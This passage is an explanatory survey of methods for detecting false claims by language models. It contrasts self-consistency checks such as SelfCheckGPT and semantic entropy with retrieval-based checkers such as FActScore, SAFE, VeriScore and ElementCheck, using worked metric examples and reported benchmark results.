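# Checking language model claims by self-consistency and by retrieved sources

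## What does each kind of check compare a claim with?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on very large collections of text to predict the next token. A likely continuation is often true, but not always, and models write false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Because readers can't identify them by their style, researchers have built automatic detectors, and much of that work uses one of two comparisons. A consistency check compares the model's answer with other answers from the same model, while a retrieval check compares it with documents or database entries found for the purpose.

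*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared short biographies from PerplexityAI, a language model coupled to a search engine, with Wikipedia. One biography said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, a date still in the future when the paper came out that May. The Wikipedia article gives the date as November 2020.

A retrieval check finds the article, compares the two sentences and detects that their dates conflict. A consistency check instead asks the same model again when Teixeira became a citizen, perhaps ten times, and compares the replies with each other, without using the article. If the replies vary by several years, that is evidence against the claim. If all ten give 25 November 2023, the check detects no problem. Min and colleagues did not repeat the question, so either outcome is possible for this sentence.

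### Claims, samples and references

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. One sentence can contain several claims, so whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information.

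A sample is one of several answers a model generates to the same question with randomness switched on. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model takes the most likely token at each step, which produces its "greedy" answer. There is no standard sampling procedure. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) drew twenty samples at temperature 1, while *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) drew ten at the same temperature for short questions. A reference is any outside record that someone can judge a claim against, such as an article, a database entry or a known answer.

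Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, supply the formal split between two kinds of error. Take a question, the model's greedy answer *r*, and *k* samples *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. If *r* is wrong and

*r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*ₖ ≡ *r*,

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as", then *r* is a self-consistent error. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error. Tan and colleagues used fifteen samples at temperature 0.5, so a single dissenting sample was enough to make an error inconsistent. The label therefore belongs to the error and the sampling set-up together. Drawing further samples can turn a self-consistent error into an inconsistent one and never the reverse.

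### Neither comparison measures truth

A consistency check measures how much a model's sampled answers differ. Manakul and colleagues reason that facts the model learned well in training tend to recur across samples, while invented claims tend to diverge. This pattern is empirical, and it fails when the training text itself repeated a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from what their method can detect. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

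A retrieval check measures how well a claim fits a text. Min and colleagues say explicitly that they test whether a chosen source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true everywhere. The difference is visible in their review of thirty PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. In thirteen cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In seven, Wikipedia did not mention the fact but probably would have if it were true. Three were annotation errors, typically because the subject's own Wikipedia page did not mention the fact. One of those claims placed Zamfir Arbore on the staff of *Românul*, which the Wikipedia article on *Românul* confirms but the article on Arbore omits. In one further case, Wikipedia contradicted itself, with a table crediting a film producer with one award and the prose crediting him with several.

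The same method can make both comparisons. In the strongest version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model receives one sentence from a biography and a context passage, and answers yes or no to whether the context supports the sentence. Manakul and colleagues first used samples from the model being checked as the context, then replaced them with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, keeping everything else the same. On 238 passages written by GPT-3, the correlation between the passage scores and human judgements of accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.86. However, the experimenters supplied a paragraph already known to be about the right subject, which a working retrieval check would have to find first.

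### Four combinations

Because the comparisons are independent in principle, a claim can pass one and fail the other.

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | Probably true. The model and the source may still share a mistake. | A self-consistent error, or a true fact that the source lacks. |
| **Samples vary** | Probably true, but the model's hold on the fact is weak, or the samples differ only in detail. | Probably an inconsistent error. |

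The Teixeira claim belongs in the right-hand column, and only resampling could show which row it belongs in. Farquhar and colleagues' paper gives examples from Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open model, that fill three of the cells if the dataset's answer stands in for the source. Asked which country has fado as its national music, the model correctly answered Portugal every time. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function in each sample, including regulating the cell skeleton and regulating meiosis, but the recorded answer is lipid transfer. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both agree with the recorded answer, 1998, but the software that groups answers by meaning put them in separate groups, so the claim looked unreliable. The paper's examples include none for the fourth cell, a wrong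 answer that stays the same in every sample, which resampling cannot detect.

Claims in the top left cell may also be false. A model trained on Wikipedia can repeat one of its errors and pass both tests if the claim is checked against Wikipedia.

"Does not support" can also mean either that a source contradicts a claim or that it doesn't address it. Min and colleagues give both cases the same label. A later protocol, in *It's All Training* (2026), separates them. A judge model splits an answer about, say, the Roman general Scipio Africanus into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive against the Wikipedia article. The distinction matters most when the samples agree, because a contradiction then points to a self-consistent error, whereas if the source doesn't address the claim, the sensible verdict is undecided.

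### Precision, recall and AUROC

Detectors of both kinds usually give each claim a score, and the studies evaluate these scores with a few standard measures. Suppose a detector ranks ten claims from most to least suspicious, and the four false claims rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 8th.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. Moving the cut-off trades one against the other. If the detector flags the top three claims, two of them are false, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. If it flags the top six, recall rises to 3/4 and precision falls to 3/6.

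AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one false claim and one true claim, in which the false claim ranks as more suspicious. The four false claims and six true ones make 24 pairs. The false claims in places 1 and 2 each rank above all six true claims, the one in place 5 ranks above four, and the one in place 8 ranks above two. That is 18 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

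The figure is an average over the errors in the test, so it depends heavily on which errors are included and hides the differences between them. Suppose the false claim in place 8 ranked so low because the model repeated it in every sample. If the test contained only that error and the six true claims, the same detector would score 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. If the false claims in places 1 and 2 replaced that error, it would score a perfect 1.

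Precision also depends on the proportion of false claims. In Manakul and colleagues' data, 73% of the 1,908 sentences were inaccurate, so flagging sentences at random already gives a precision of about 73%. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all cut-offs and has the same baseline. Their best result, 93.4, is good, but it should be compared with 73 rather than with zero. Min and colleagues use "precision" in a different sense. Their "factual precision" is the share of a model's own claims that a source supports (58% for ChatGPT in 2023), so it measures the accuracy of the model that wrote the biographies, not the performance of a detector.

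### Other signals that need no reference

Someone without a source can also check a claim by looking at the probabilities the model assigned to the claim's tokens. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, so whichever word it produces is likely to be wrong. A detector can score a sentence by the average negative log probability of its tokens, or by its least likely token. Unlike a consistency check, this needs only one answer. It does require access to the probabilities, which ChatGPT did not expose in early 2023. It also has trouble with paraphrase, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but are different token sequences with their own probabilities.

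Another alternative is a probe, a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect these states for many answers already marked right or wrong, and train a small network to tell the two groups apart. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Probes can also be fragile. The one that Farquhar and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the new questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. In self-evaluation, another method, the experimenter asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads off the probability of "True".

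Studies group these signals differently, which matters because the signals can fail in different places. Tan and colleagues test the four as separate families, and a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also lists them separately. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, group thirteen methods of all these kinds as "hallucination detection" and compare that group with retrieval. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) classifies Farquhar and colleagues' method with those that read internal states and SelfCheckGPT with those that draw samples, although both methods draw samples and compare them.

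Consistency checks are easy to confuse with methods based on token probabilities, because some checks use both. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, groups samples by meaning and calculates how widely they spread over the groups. Its standard form weights each group by token probabilities. A "discrete" form only counts the samples in each group, so it needs nothing but text, and it performed about as well in their tests. Both forms are consistency checks, because both compare samples with each other. A finding about "hallucination detection" in general may come mostly from methods that query the model only once, so it is weak evidence about consistency checks unless the results are separated by method.

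### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation when it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They treat consistently wrong answers as a different problem. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that persists through every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tested, with the model never giving the right answer or admitting doubt. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

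An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how much the definitions differ. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call this a typical confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion" if the model's default answer is the wrong one, because some setting produces the right answer.

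The two senses of "confabulation" can overlap. Kim and colleagues require every answer to be wrong, but the wrong answers can differ. A model that invents a new function for STARD10 on each attempt, and never gives the right one however the question is worded, would be confabulating by both definitions. "Self-consistent error" and "inconsistent error" are safer terms because they have not been defined in two ways.

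### Why the two traditions grew apart

Retrieval checks are the older line of work. They come from information retrieval and fake news detection, where the statement is already written and its author hardly matters. The standard datasets reflect this. FEVER, a widely used one, consists of fixed, labeled claims. Su and colleagues trace the separation between retrieval checks and consistency checks to this kind of data. They point out that no language model generated FEVER's claims, so a consistency check cannot run on them because there is nothing to resample, no token probability to read and no hidden state to probe.

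Consistency checks came from work in 2023 by Manakul and colleagues, who could question a model as often as they liked but could not see its internals and had no database broad enough to cover everything it might write about. No standard dataset existed, so they had to generate and label their own test passages. Storing those passages for reuse helps only for a while, because one model's answers don't show how the next model will perform. Su and colleagues instead kept only the questions and known answers and had each model produce fresh answers, so that both kinds of check could judge the same claim.

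## How does each check turn a claim into a verdict?

Suppose a chat model without access to a search engine writes that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. A consistency check of that claim returns a number, and the user has to decide how high it must be before the claim counts as suspect. A retrieval check returns a label, such as "supported" or "refuted", along with the text used to choose it.

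### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT has five versions, and the most accurate is the prompting version, in which a judge model gives yes-or-no answers. The checker has the model write one biography of Teixeira at temperature 0 and *n* more at temperature 1, then puts the sentence to the judge with each of these samples in turn. Manakul and colleagues count each yes as 0, each no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and take the average:

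*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

If 8 of 20 samples support the date and 12 don't, the score is 12/20, or 0.6. If the judge's reply is unclear for two of those 12, the score is 11/20, or 0.55. GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time, so unclear replies are rare. A passage's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

A "no" can mean that a sample gives another date, or that it doesn't mention Teixeira's citizenship at all. A fresh biography may leave out minor details, so a true but minor fact can collect many noes. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT handles omissions differently. A small classifier reads each sample with the sentence and produces one raw score for entailment (*z*ₑ), one for contradiction (*z*꜀) and one for neutral. The method drops the neutral score and calculates

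*P*(contradiction) = exp(*z*꜀) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀)),

then averages this over the samples. A sample that doesn't mention citizenship therefore adds whatever ratio the two remaining scores happen to have, which may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The other three versions compare the wording more crudely. One finds the most similar sentence in each sample and scores the similarity. Another writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether a separate question-answering system picks the same options after reading the original passage as after reading each sample. The third, which takes the least compute, counts words. It scores a sentence by whichever of its words is rarest across the answer and all the samples, so "2023" would stand out if nearly every sample gave 2020.

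For the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages. Manakul and colleagues drew the subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, so that none would be very obscure. Annotators labelled 761 of the 1,908 sentences as entirely invented, 631 as partly wrong and 516 as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and where they disagreed, the researchers used the harsher label. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve.

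| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities, average token | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The two versions that compare meanings did better than anything based on token probabilities, although those probabilities came from the model that wrote the text. The test was easy in one respect, because GPT-3 had entirely invented 32 of the 238 passages. Manakul and colleagues also set the harder task of finding the entirely invented sentences in the other 206 passages. This task is closer to ordinary use, where a mostly sound text contains a few inventions. The best score on it was 53.2, against 29.7 for chance.

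These 2023 results cover one model, GPT-3, on passages mostly about people. They showed that the method could work, but they are a poor guide to how well it works on a current model that makes fewer and different mistakes.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy starts with a question instead of a sentence. The checker asks the model ten times when Teixeira became an American citizen. An entailment model then checks the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "November 2020" and "He became a citizen in November 2020" imply each other in the context of the question. "2020" does not imply "November 2020", so it goes into a separate group. This kind of split made the correct answers about BSkyB look unreliable.

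Let *p* be the share of samples in a group. The discrete form of semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose that six samples say November 2020, three say November 2023 and one says March 2019. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the calculation is

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90.

Entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the highest possible entropy for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0 whether the repeated date is right or wrong.

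Kang and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty scores for a question and uncertainty scores for a particular answer to it. Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so in the example it is 0.90 nats whichever date appears in the biography. A SelfCheckGPT-style vote over the same ten samples would score each answer separately, giving 0.4 to November 2020, 0.7 to November 2023 and 0.9 to March 2019. The vote is therefore more useful for judging one given date, but it ignores how the dissenting samples are distributed. If the four samples that disagree with November 2020 each gave a different date, November 2020 would still score 0.4, while the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23 nats.

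Neither number is the probability that the claim is false. To get a verdict, the user has to set a threshold and flag every claim that scores above it, and a threshold that works well for one model or subject may work badly for another.

### From a sentence to a searchable claim

A retrieval check needs more preparation before it can compare anything. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes three usual stages: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence for each claim, and judging the claim against the evidence. Most of the design choices concern the first stage, because a badly written claim leads to a useless search.

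A claim has to make sense on its own before a checker can search for evidence about it. If a biography reads, "He became an American citizen on 25 November 2023," the checker has to replace "He" with "Glover Teixeira". FActScore, the method from Min and colleagues, skips this step. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" without replacing "His".

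VeriScore, a checker built by Song and colleagues, resolves pronouns as it extracts claims. A language model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and writes out claims that need no further context. It extracts only what Song and colleagues call verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The model skips opinions, advice and fiction. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

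VeriScore then searches Google for the claim itself and collects the title, link and snippet (the few lines of text under the link) of up to ten results. Annotators found that the first result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3%.

A claim is supported if the evidence supports every part of it, and refuted if the evidence contradicts at least one part. In the example, "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen" is one part and "on 25 November 2023" is another. A snippet that dates the event to November 2020 supports the first part but contradicts the date, so the claim is refuted. The verdict is undecided if the search finds only reports of Teixeira's fights, or if some results support a part and others contradict it.

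Song and colleagues had three annotators apply these rules by hand to 320 claims. They marked 176 (55%) as supported and only 9 (2.8%) as contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, almost always because some part of the claim had no evidence either way. For example, one claim was that a journal published a systematic review in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine. No search can settle this claim because it doesn't identify the review. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they shared. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" label for the automatic version. A VeriScore user therefore can't tell from the label whether a claim was contradicted or inconclusive.

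### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore checks only biographies and uses only Wikipedia as its source. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, splits a biography into atomic facts, and a retriever picks out relevant passages. An evaluator model then reads the passages, the fact and the words "True or False?". In one variant, a fact must also pass a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well a model that looks up similar text can restore the hidden word.

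Min and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human annotation, which cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. The figures below are the percentages of facts that each evaluator counted as supported.

| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
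|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| A small LLaMA model with retrieval and the second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but this holds only when the best evaluator is chosen for each system. No single evaluator stays within two points for all three systems. The error rate also compares averages, in which opposite mistakes cancel out. If an evaluator passes ten false facts and rejects ten true ones, its percentage is still exactly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, even though the LLaMA model came closer to the human average for two of the three systems. The test therefore supports using FActScore to rate models, but it is weaker evidence that a reader can rely on the verdict for a single claim.

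Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia and is meant for any subject. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references and decides whether each claim is relevant to the question. For each relevant claim, it then writes search queries and reads the results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), SAFE labels each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

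SAFE's best-known result is a comparison with paid crowd workers. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with the workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76% of a random sample of 100 disagreements, which suggested that a machine could replace human raters. However, Song and colleagues point out that the evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, so it provides little evidence of how well SAFE works on the wider range of subjects it was meant for.

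They also examined the claims that SAFE extracts. Some are trivial ("3.2 is a number") and others are private ("My grandpa assembled a TV"). SAFE split one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If each claim counts separately, one sentence can shift the score for the whole text. The relevance check should remove such material, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed checkable claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) still gives this as a reason for caution.

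### The successors

VeriScore has become a common replacement for both. Three annotators preferred its lists of extracted claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements, but the comparison favoured VeriScore. The annotators were instructed to prefer the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimise. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which should filter out such content. The examples of trivial claims are convincing, but the margin is probably too large.

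*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) chose VeriScore because its claims are more sensible and because Google covers more topics than Wikipedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that FActScore's released code comes with an outdated copy of Wikipedia. The older methods are still used with newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), for example, runs FActScore and SAFE on GPT-5.4.

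Later work has mostly tried to reduce the time and computation that checking takes. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to judge them, which takes about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore instead uses each sentence unchanged as a search query and puts all the snippets into one prompt. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model then extracts and judges every claim in a single pass. This is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. Because VeriScore also produced the training labels, the correlation shows how closely the new model reproduces VeriScore's scores, not whether either method is accurate. The match is looser for individual claims, with about 66% of VeriScore's claims reappearing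 with the same label, 18% reappearing with a different one, and 15% not reappearing.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question whether splitting is necessary. They keep the sentence whole and map the connections it makes between people, places and things. If the connections are few and close together, a model judges the sentence in one go against ten search results. Otherwise it judges each connection separately. Where the evidence is inconclusive, the system rewrites that part of the sentence as a new claim and searches again.

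The second search matters more than the amount of evidence. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one search with ten results per sentence caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the results to twenty lowered this to 11%. Adding the second search while keeping ten results raised it from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences labelled correctly from 95% to 89%.

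ElementCheck also restores the "undecided" verdict, which VeriScore had merged with "refuted". Wang and colleagues compared the two on 2,468 sentences that both had covered, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label so that the most common one doesn't dominate. With two labels, VeriScore scored 74.4% and ElementCheck 73.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With "refuted" and "undecided" as separate labels, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%, where guessing would give 33%. ElementCheck is therefore better at telling false claims from unproven ones, though it still often gets them wrong.

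EAVer (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in avoiding searches. It is a small model trained to run the whole check itself. It groups claims about the same subject, judges a group directly if it is confident about every claim, and otherwise searches once for the whole group. The table shows results on 6,954 human-labelled claims, except for the search counts, which are averages over two datasets. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

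| System | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 74.1 | 36% |

SAFE passed about two thirds of the unsupported claims. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness on two sets of scientific texts from outside that benchmark, where SAFE's balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini was 52.6% and 51.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both teams were comparing SAFE with their own systems, but their results agree. These results are compatible with SAFE's 72% agreement with crowd workers, because a checker that passes nearly everything will agree with human raters most of the time if most of the claims are true.

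The rows without search are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues ran the older pipelines on GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than any of them. This may be partly because the scoring counts a claim only if its wording resembles one that a human extracted. Claims from FActScore and VeriScore often failed to match, so these two pipelines were graded on a different selection. They also let fewer unsupported claims through than GPT-4.1 did alone. On a second dataset, every search pipeline beat GPT-4.1 alone, but VeriScore produced the labels there, which favours systems that work in a similar way. These results show that a search step adds little unless the extraction, the query and the final judgement are also good.

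EAVer runs fewer searches by relying on the model's own confidence. FIRE, an earlier system, does the same, one claim at a time, and a step in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* skips the search when confidence reaches 0.995. When these systems skip the search, they don't check the claim against a retrieved source, so a confident mistake can pass.

### Calls, access and answers

The number of calls each check needs is easiest to compare on a single text. Wang and colleagues counted the calls that each retrieval system made per response, using responses that averaged 31 sentences. The SelfCheckGPT figures are calculated from its design, which needs one judgement for each sentence against each sample.

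| Check | New text from the generating model | Judging and other model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 20 full answers | 620 | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 4 samples | 4 full answers | 124 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples, one short question | 10 short answers | Up to 90 entailment judgements | 0 |
| SAFE | None | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | None | 45 | 34 |
| ElementCheck | None | 26 | 21 |

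A consistency check saves on searches but takes a lot of computation on long texts. Manakul and colleagues call the prompting version computationally heavy and suggest the entailment version as the practical choice, since a small classifier can make the 620 judgements. Using fewer samples also reduces the computation, and with 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Semantic entropy takes little computation for one short question, but a long answer contains many claims, and each would need its own question and samples.

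Studies report different numbers of calls for the same retrieval system, SAFE, because their texts and settings differ. Zheng and colleagues calculate that SAFE can need 13 calls for one claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. Wang and colleagues' figures imply about one search per claim, so their version of SAFE seldom or never used its full search allowance. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that rewriting and relevance checks took 35 minutes per 100 claims when GPT-4 processed one claim at a time.

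The two approaches differ more in whether they need access to the generating model than in cost. A consistency check needs the model that wrote the text and the original prompt, so it can't run on a sentence found on a website or on FEVER's claims. Min and colleagues left SelfCheckGPT out of their main comparison partly for this reason. They also considered it inapplicable to PerplexityAI, the system that wrote the sentence, because its outputs are not deterministic. Another model is a weak substitute for the original. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with token probabilities from LLaMA, the results ranged from 74 to 81, against 73 for chance and 81 to 88 for GPT-3's own probabilities. A retrieval check needs only the text and a source, so it works equally well on a sentence from an unknown model or from a person. However, it depends on the search engine, which may return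 different pages for the same query next month.

A consistency check can't establish the right answer. In the split of six, three and one, the largest group makes November 2020 a candidate but doesn't show that it is correct. A retrieval check that refutes a claim usually also finds the correction, as when the passage that contradicts 25 November 2023 gives November 2020. An undecided verdict provides no correction, and it was far more common than a refutation among the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators could not mark as supported.

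## Which errors does a consistency check miss?

If a model gives 25 November 2023 every time someone asks when Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, comparing its answers won't reveal that the date is wrong. Tan and colleagues measured how often models make these self-consistent errors and how well existing detectors find them.

The researchers used short questions from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Each model answered at temperature 0, and a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared the answer with the dataset's answer. When the researchers reviewed 300 of the judge's decisions by hand, they disagreed with one. They discarded refusals, drew fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 for each wrong answer, and used an entailment model to decide which errors were self-consistent.

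The researchers then built two test sets for each model and dataset. One mixed self-consistent errors with correct answers, and the other mixed the same number of inconsistent errors with equally many correct answers. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, so each detector has eight scores for each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC values and the average drop.

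| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy, the only consistency check in the table, did best on inconsistent errors among the methods that need no training, but it did worst on self-consistent errors, where it was often worse than guessing.

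### How much of the drop comes from the selection

Much of that drop follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They put an error in the self-consistent set because fifteen samples agreed. Semantic entropy measures disagreement, and the ten samples used to compute it were drawn at the same temperature, so they were unlikely to disagree.

An example shows why the AUROC can fall below 0.5. Suppose every self-consistent error has zero entropy, and a fifth of the correct answers have at least one sample that disagrees with the others. If we pair every error with every correct answer, the correct answer has higher entropy in a fifth of the pairs. The remaining pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.8/2, or 0.40, which is within the range that Tan and colleagues measured.

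The selection also inflates semantic entropy's score on the other test set, where every error had at least one dissenting sample. In ordinary use, both kinds of error occur. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the score for a mixture is the weighted average of the two scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the score is 0.88 for errors with a dissenting sample and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. If a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, the overall score is about 0.80, and if half are, it is 0.67.

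The results for the other detectors are more informative, because their scores weren't used to select the errors. The selection probably still affects token probability indirectly, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. On average, the probes scored highest on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about these errors that the samples don't.

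### Larger models

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

A consistency check can perform worse overall on a more accurate model. Suppose a small model makes 40 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors, but the self-consistent share rises from a fifth to a half. With the SciQ scores, the check's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.67, even though it detects each kind of error as well as before.

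The count doesn't show that larger models keep the same errors. They may correct some of a small model's self-consistent errors but consistently give one wrong answer to questions where the small model's answers varied. The total also depends on temperature, and at temperature 1 the answers to some of these questions would probably vary. All nine models date from 2024, so it's unclear whether the trend continues in the much stronger models of 2026.

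### A better score would add little

One possible remedy is a more sensitive way of scoring the samples. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this could help. They point out that five existing scores, including semantic entropy, all start from the same table. For ten samples, the table is ten by ten, and each cell holds an entailment model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far one sample implies another. The scores differ only in how they reduce these hundred numbers to one. The simplest, mean pairwise distance, is 1 minus the average of the cells.

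To approximate the best possible score, the researchers trained a small neural network on tables labelled with the correct verdict, then tested it on new tables. Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B supplied the answers, using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD. In every setting, the best existing score did nearly as well as the trained network. Different scores were best in different settings, so a user would need some labelled answers to choose one.

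The network only approximates the ceiling, so a different design might do somewhat better on errors where the samples vary. No design can help with self-consistent errors. If all ten samples mean the same thing, an ideal entailment model fills the table with ones whether the answer is right or wrong, so any function of that table returns the same score in both cases.

### Rewording the question

Resampling leaves the question unchanged, so it can't reveal an error that depends on the wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *SAC3*, using the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" It is prime, but the model kept answering no, usually on the grounds that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked whether 3691's only factors were itself and one, the same model answered yes.

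The SAC3 method first has the model write ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The model answers each remaining version once at temperature 0. The method then uses another prompt to compare each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of rewordings that lead to a different conclusion.

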